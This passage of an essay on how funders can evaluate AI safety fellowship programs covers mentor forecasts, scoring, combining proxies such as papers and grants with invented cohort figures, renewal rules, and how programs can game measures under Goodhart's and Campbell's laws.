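When a mentor gives a fellow 7 out of 10, no later event can show that the mentor was right or wrong. MATS has asked better questions, about specific achievements. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that of 56 fellows, 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could found a new AI safety research organisation. MATS can now look up what those fellows have done, but the answers are hard to score because they are about what fellows could do, and a fellow who never founds an organisation may still have been able to.

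A forecast avoids this by giving a probability and a date. For example, a mentor could estimate the chance that a fellow will direct the research of at least two other people within four years of starting the fellowship. The program would then keep the estimate until the four years are up.

The usual way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the fellow leads and 0 if not, then average the squares. Lower scores are better. Suppose mentors make forecasts for 200 fellows, 20 of whom are leading by the deadline.

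| Forecasts | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.090 |
| 30% for everyone | 0.130 |
| 30% for 40 fellows, of whom 12 lead, and 5% for the other 160, of whom 8 lead | 0.080 |

The mentors in the last row know something useful, since the fellows they favoured were six times as likely to lead as the others. Their score is only slightly better than giving everyone the base rate, because leading is rare. Mentors who were generous to everyone would score worse than the base rate, so this kind of scoring discourages the inflation that makes ordinary ratings so uninformative. Telling these groups of mentors apart would take many forecasts. Even if a 30% forecast were exactly right for each of 40 fellows, anywhere from about 6 to 18 of them could end up leading by chance. A program should therefore pool forecasts from many mentors rather than try to identify which mentors forecast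 well.

More than one person should rate each fellow, separately at first. If a single rating has a correlation of 0.20 with later leadership, and two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.40 with each other, the average of the two scores has a correlation of about 0.24 with leadership, a modest gain. A second rater also helps detect a halo effect. If mentors' scores for skill correlate much more strongly with their own scores for commitment than with other raters' scores for skill, the ratings mostly reflect a general impression.

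A co-mentor or close collaborator would be a better second rater than staff who coach fellows, because fellows might stop telling their coaches about problems if those coaches also rated them. After giving separate ratings, the raters could discuss the fellow and revise their answers, noting how confident they are. The program should keep both the original and revised ratings, because Baig and colleagues found that discussion did not improve agreement in general.

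Mentors can also answer factual questions, such as who proposed the research question, whether the fellow changed the plan when results were disappointing, and whether the fellow guided anyone else's work. The answers depend less on the mentor's general impression of the fellow than a score for "research execution" does, and they describe work closer to what a research lead does.

Mentors are likely to forecast more honestly if the program collects their forecasts after it has decided on extensions and promises not to show them to fellows, employers or grantmakers. It should also ask whether the mentor plans to hire the fellow or recommend them for a job, since a mentor who can offer a fellow a team to run can make the forecast come true. If mentors also forecast an outcome that will be known sooner, such as whether the fellow will supervise another researcher within two years, the program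 can check whether those forecasts beat the base rate two years before the leadership forecasts come due.

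## Using proxies in a yearly renewal decision

A funder deciding whether to renew may have papers, grants, mentor forecasts and a retention figure for each cohort. AI safety funders have published little about how they use such evidence to decide.

### How funders say they evaluate programs

The fullest account comes from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds efforts to bring people into the field and train them, and which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) describes surveys the team ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its grants. The respondents worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to. In 2023, 60% named a program or organisation that the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. University groups came first, at 25%. Only six of 329 people named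 MATS, which was less than two years old at the time.

The survey shows how people already in or near the field got there. Like the study of prominent scientists, it leaves out people who went through the same programs and then did something else. It also relies on respondents' own views of what changed their careers, and it counts impactful work of any kind, so it can't show which programs produce research leads.

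Another Coefficient Giving team has described a more definite criterion for programs that steer people into high-impact careers in many fields. According to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), the team judged its most common type of grant, to career advising and fellowship programs in countries such as Sweden and Poland, by how many high-impact career moves each could bring about for its cost. Applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and the team is considering setting clearer standards. One of its 28 grants helps the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in governments, measure its long-term effect on careers. An AI safety fellowship could ask its funder for similar help.

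The capacity-building team's open call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, describes the kinds of project it wants but sets no outcome measures. Coefficient Giving's recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that staff learn from watching what past grants achieved and from private information about grantees. This knowledge may well be better than anything public, but outsiders can't check it. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund seem to have rarely used explicit calculations. A 2023 guess was that they made a rough numerical estimate for 5% to 20% of grants. One grantmaker, commenting on the alumni data that Clay collected, said they found fellowships "a bit puzzling to evaluate".

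### The procedure

A funder and a program can agree on the following steps when they sign a grant.

1. Write down the later outcome and the date on which someone will check it.
2. Choose three or four proxies that fail for different reasons.
3. Record them 12, 24 and 36 months after each fellow's first day, for every fellow, including those who don't reply.
4. Test the proxies on the oldest cohorts.
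5. Report every estimate with its margin of error.
6. Decide which results would lead to which decision, before anyone opens the new records.

The date in the first step depends partly on what the funder expects from AI. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's post, one reader said they would already give less priority to early-career people, because AI systems may soon be better than them at research. Another replied that little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research, and that newcomers can use the same systems to catch up. A funder who agrees with the first reader has little reason to care who will lead a team in 2036, and should state an earlier outcome as the program's goal and judge the program on that.

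Entering the field takes much less time than becoming a research leader. Kairos (2026), which runs the mentorship program SPAR, used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. A funder who only wants people to enter the field could therefore see most of the results within a year.

For the second step, papers and citations are a poor pair because a famous co-author or a fast-moving topic raises both. A better set is a paper, a grant from an unconnected funder and a record of who chose the fellow's current question, since a single outside change is less likely to inflate all three. A surge of philanthropic money would raise the number of grants but wouldn't change who chooses the questions. AI writing tools would lead to more papers without making outside funders more likely to award grants.

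For the third step, the program can't rely on surveys alone. In a recent retrospective, Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants in full-time AI safety jobs, and staff checked each match by hand. They found about 80 people, but Kairos doesn't report how many participants it searched for, so readers can't calculate a rate. The same search would be more useful if the program published one line for every fellow, including those listed as "not found".

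### What a second proxy adds

In the invented cohort of 200 fellows, the base rate was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A paper was 3.5 times as common among future leads as among the others, so it raises a fellow's odds to 3.5 to 9, or 28%. Suppose a grant from an outside funder is twice as common among future leads (50% against 25%). If grants and papers are independent, a fellow with both has odds of 7 to 9, or about 44%. A high mentor forecast that was also twice as common among future leads would raise the chance to 61%.

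Independence here means that, among fellows who go on to lead, those with papers are no more likely to have a grant than those without, and that the same is true among fellows who never lead. This will rarely be true in practice. Grant reviewers read publication lists, so a paper can help a fellow win a grant. The mentor who gives a high rating has often co-written the paper and may also have written the grant reference. A good rating can also win a fellow an extension, which gives them time to finish a paper.

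The table keeps the same totals for papers and grants, but now most of the leads with grants also have papers.

| Invented cohort | Paper and grant | Paper only | Grant only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future leads | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Others | 18 | 18 | 27 | 117 | 180 |
| Chance of leading | 33% | 22% | 4% | 4% | 10% |

Nine of the 27 fellows with both proxies are leads, so a fellow with both has a 33% chance of leading instead of 44%. An evaluator who assumed the proxies were independent would expect about 12 leads. The third proxy would probably overlap with the first two as well, so the 61% could be even further off.

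Data from an old cohort can show this overlap but can't measure it well. The overlap is clear among the 180 others, where half of those with a paper have a grant, compared with 19% of those without. Among the leads, nine of the 14 with a paper have a grant, compared with one of the six without, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. Taking the 33% straight from the table is safer than multiplying the two ratios, but it is based on only 27 fellows and has a margin of error of about 18 points.

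As with a single proxy, the result depends on the base rate. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5% to 10% of participants in that part-time introductory program plausibly become AI safety researchers, and fewer will lead research. If the base rate were 2%, a fellow with both proxies would have a 12.5% chance of leading research, even if the proxies were independent.

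### Counting, weighting or fitting a model

The simplest way to combine proxies is to give each fellow one point for each proxy they meet. A funder can also choose weights by judgment, such as two points for a paper and one for a grant, or fit the weights to the old cohort with a statistical model. In the table above, the simple count has an AUC of 0.74, papers alone 0.75, and both the judgment weights and the fully fitted model 0.76. Counting a grant the same as a paper ranks fellows slightly worse than using papers alone, because in this cohort a grant adds no predictive value for a fellow without a paper.

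With only 20 leads, each of these AUCs has a margin of about 0.13, so the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. The fitted model's score is also inflated because the model was tested on the same fellows used to fit its weights. The model ranks fellows with only a grant (one of 28 became a lead) just below those with neither a grant nor a paper (five of 122). If one of those five leads had happened to win a grant, the rates would have been 7% and 3%, and the model would have reversed the ranking, changing how the program judged every later fellow with a grant and no paper.

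A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten outcomes for each weight in a model. Twenty leads would therefore support two weights, and most AI safety cohorts have fewer leads than that. For now, a funder does best with a count or with rough weights chosen in advance. Adjusting those weights after seeing the results amounts to fitting a model without disclosing it.

Fitted models would become worthwhile if programs pooled their records. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants, and hopes it could eventually track the impact of training programs too. People can opt out, so the database will also be missing some fellows.

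### One renewal, worked through

Suppose the invented fellowship now takes 100 fellows a year and asks for $4 million to run another year. The program and its funder have agreed to use papers within 18 months as the main proxy for the program as a whole, with outside grants and self-chosen projects as checks. They will hold a full review if the latest cohort with a 24-month record has 20 or fewer papers. Fellows the program can't trace count as having no paper, which gives it a reason to look hard for them.

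The latest such cohort started two years ago. Of its 100 fellows, 21 have a paper, 71 don't, and the program can't trace the other eight. With the correction formula from epidemiology, the estimated share who will become leads is 2% if none of the eight has a paper and 18% if all of them do. That 16-point difference is nearly as large as the margin of error on either estimate, which is about 20 points.

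In the two cohorts before that, 24 and 27 fellows had a paper, and every fellow was traced. Across all three cohorts, 72 of 300 fellows have a paper, or 80 if the eight untraced fellows all do. The estimated share of future leads is therefore 8% to 13%, with a margin of about 15 points. An honest report to the funder would give a range from 0% to about 28%.

The rule does not call for a review, so the funder renews. If one paper had come out a month too late, the rule would have called for a review. The next table shows how often rules of this kind trigger a review, assuming the 70% and 20% from the old cohort are exact.

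| A review follows if there are | When 10% of fellows become leads | When no fellows do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer papers in one cohort of 100 | 1% | 13% |
| 20 or fewer papers in one cohort of 100 | 15% | 56% |
| 67 or fewer papers in three cohorts of 100 | 16% | 86% |

The strict rule in the first row almost never flags a good program, but it would miss seven out of eight programs that produce no leads. A more realistic weak program, which produces half as many leads as a good one, would be even harder to detect.

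### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence a funder needs before ending a program depends on how much harm wrongly ending it would do, compared with wrongly renewing it. Ending a good program scatters its staff and mentors. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers wrote that their savings were running out, and that a program is hard to restart once its organisers move on. They were then running 26 projects with 130 participants, and needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal version the next year. The camp has continued since then, so losing a funder doesn't always end a program, but many programs have only one large funder.

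Renewing a weak program uses up grant money and the time of fellows and mentors. Even the grant's size can be hard to establish from public records. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) puts the two grants for MATS cohorts 6 and 7 at $3,382,029, about $1 million more than Open Philanthropy's page does. An evaluator calculating cost per result should therefore ask the program how much it spent.

Suppose the funder of the invented fellowship values a good year's results at $12 million, $8 million more than they cost, and a replacement would take two years to build. Ending a good program would then lose $16 million, while renewing a program that produces no leads for one more year would waste $4 million. The two expected losses are equal when the funder is 80% sure that the program is weak, so ending it makes sense only if the funder is more certain than that.

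Papers alone can't make the funder that sure. If one program in five is weak, a bad result under the single-cohort rule of 20 papers raises the chance that this program is weak from 20% to about 48%, and a bad result under the three-cohort rule raises it to about 58%. Either result is a good reason to read the fellows' work and interview alumni, but not enough to justify closing the program.

The answer changes if another fellowship is ready to take the same mentors and applicants. Ending a good program might then lose only $4 million, which would lower the bar to 50% and make the three-cohort result sufficient. A funder deciding on renewal may learn more by finding out where the mentors would go next than by counting papers for another year.

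Some funders, such as EA Funds, accept many failures in return for a few large successes. This makes more sense for a first grant to an untested program than for a fifth renewal, because by then the program should be able to name a success. The invented example doesn't account for unusually large successes, since it values every lead equally, although one founder might matter more than all the others in a cohort.

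### One year or three

If the funder applied the single-cohort rule of 20 papers to the invented program every year for three years, a good program would have a 38% chance of triggering at least one review, more than twice the 16% chance under a single decision based on all three cohorts. But the yearly decisions would flag 91% of programs that produce no leads, compared with 86% for the single decision, and would often flag them sooner.

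Reviews also take up grantmakers' scarce time. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, according to its recruiting post. At that rate, a week spent reviewing a familiar program again delays about $600,000 in other grants.

Coefficient Giving already makes some longer commitments. It has given Kairos $50 million for two years, which Kairos is using to hire. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and now has 12. According to Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving also recommended a two-year grant of £709,496 to the bootcamp organiser ML4Good, after supporting it in January 2025.

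A longer grant may leave a funder stuck with a program that has gone wrong. Checkpoints can reduce much of this risk if they use facts that can be established within a year. After 12 months, the funder can check whether the program filled its places, whether mentors want to return and whether the program has traced at least 95% of its fellows. After 24 months, the funder can look at the first papers by fellows funded by this grant. After 36 months, it can apply the three-cohort rule and decide on the next grant. By contrast, a funder who renews yearly and waits for 18-month papers is always judging fellows from an earlier grant, when the program may have had different staff.

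The funder can also reduce the harm from wrongly ending its support by promising at least six months of funding after any decision to stop. This gives the organisers time to find another donor and lets current fellows finish their projects.

### When people know what the funder counts

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in 1976 that the more a number is used to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in the teaching handout *Campbell's Law*). The economist Charles Goodhart had made a related point about monetary policy a year earlier. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. This can happen without dishonesty, as when the writing coach raised the number of papers without raising the number of leads.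 Campbell's law adds that relying on a number may also harm the work it is meant to measure.

A fellowship whose renewal depended on the number of papers its fellows produced within 18 months could easily raise that count. It could steer fellows towards safe, quick projects, split one study into two papers or list more people as joint first authors. It could also admit applicants whose papers were nearly finished when they applied. This last method breaks no rule and might raise the count the most, but the fellowship would turn away people with an unusual question and no results yet.

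There is good evidence that researchers respond to what institutions reward. In 2011, Italy began to tie academic promotion to citation counts and similar measures. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) found that the share of citations to Italian papers that came from within Italy then rose, with no similar rise in comparable countries. They thought the most likely explanation was that researchers were citing themselves and each other strategically.

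Evidence that such responses make research worse is weaker. The classic case is Australia, which in the 1990s began to give universities money partly according to how much they published. Linda Butler reported in 2003 that output had grown most in less-cited journals and that the country's research had lost impact. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated the analysis in 2017 with data from more years and found that both the amount and the quality of Australian research had increased. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality and can be gamed too, but a funder shouldn't assume that counting papers harms research.

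The closest parallel to a fellowship is the US job training program that Heckman and colleagues studied, because the organisations themselves were assessed. Courty and Marschke showed in 2004 that training centres chose when to report trainees as finished to maximise the centres' awards, and that this made the training less effective. A fellowship can respond to assessment in the same way even if none of its researchers behave badly.

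An evaluator is most likely to notice gaming when proxies that used to rise and fall together stop doing so. For example, papers in the invented program might rise from 25 to 40 per cohort over two years while the number of fellows running a project on their own question stays at 12. Other warning signs would be a cluster of papers in months 17 and 18, fewer citations per paper than earlier cohorts' papers had at the same age, or a growing number of papers on work that began before the fellowship. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, and AI tools alone might account for the extra papers, so the right response is to read some of them.

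The handout on Campbell's law recommends guarding measurements better rather than giving them up. For a fellowship, the most useful safeguard is probably to ask each fellow for one piece of work and have someone outside the program read it, because fellows then gain nothing by splitting a study into two papers. The funder can also pick ten fellows at random from each cohort and check who chose their research questions. It can limit the count to work that began after the fellow's first day, and pay an outsider to collect the records.

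The funder should also avoid tying a set sum to a set number of papers. Instead, it can make part of the grant depend on complete records and pay the same amount whether the results are good or bad. A program would then lose money if it lost track of its less successful fellows, whom it would otherwise have the least reason to find.
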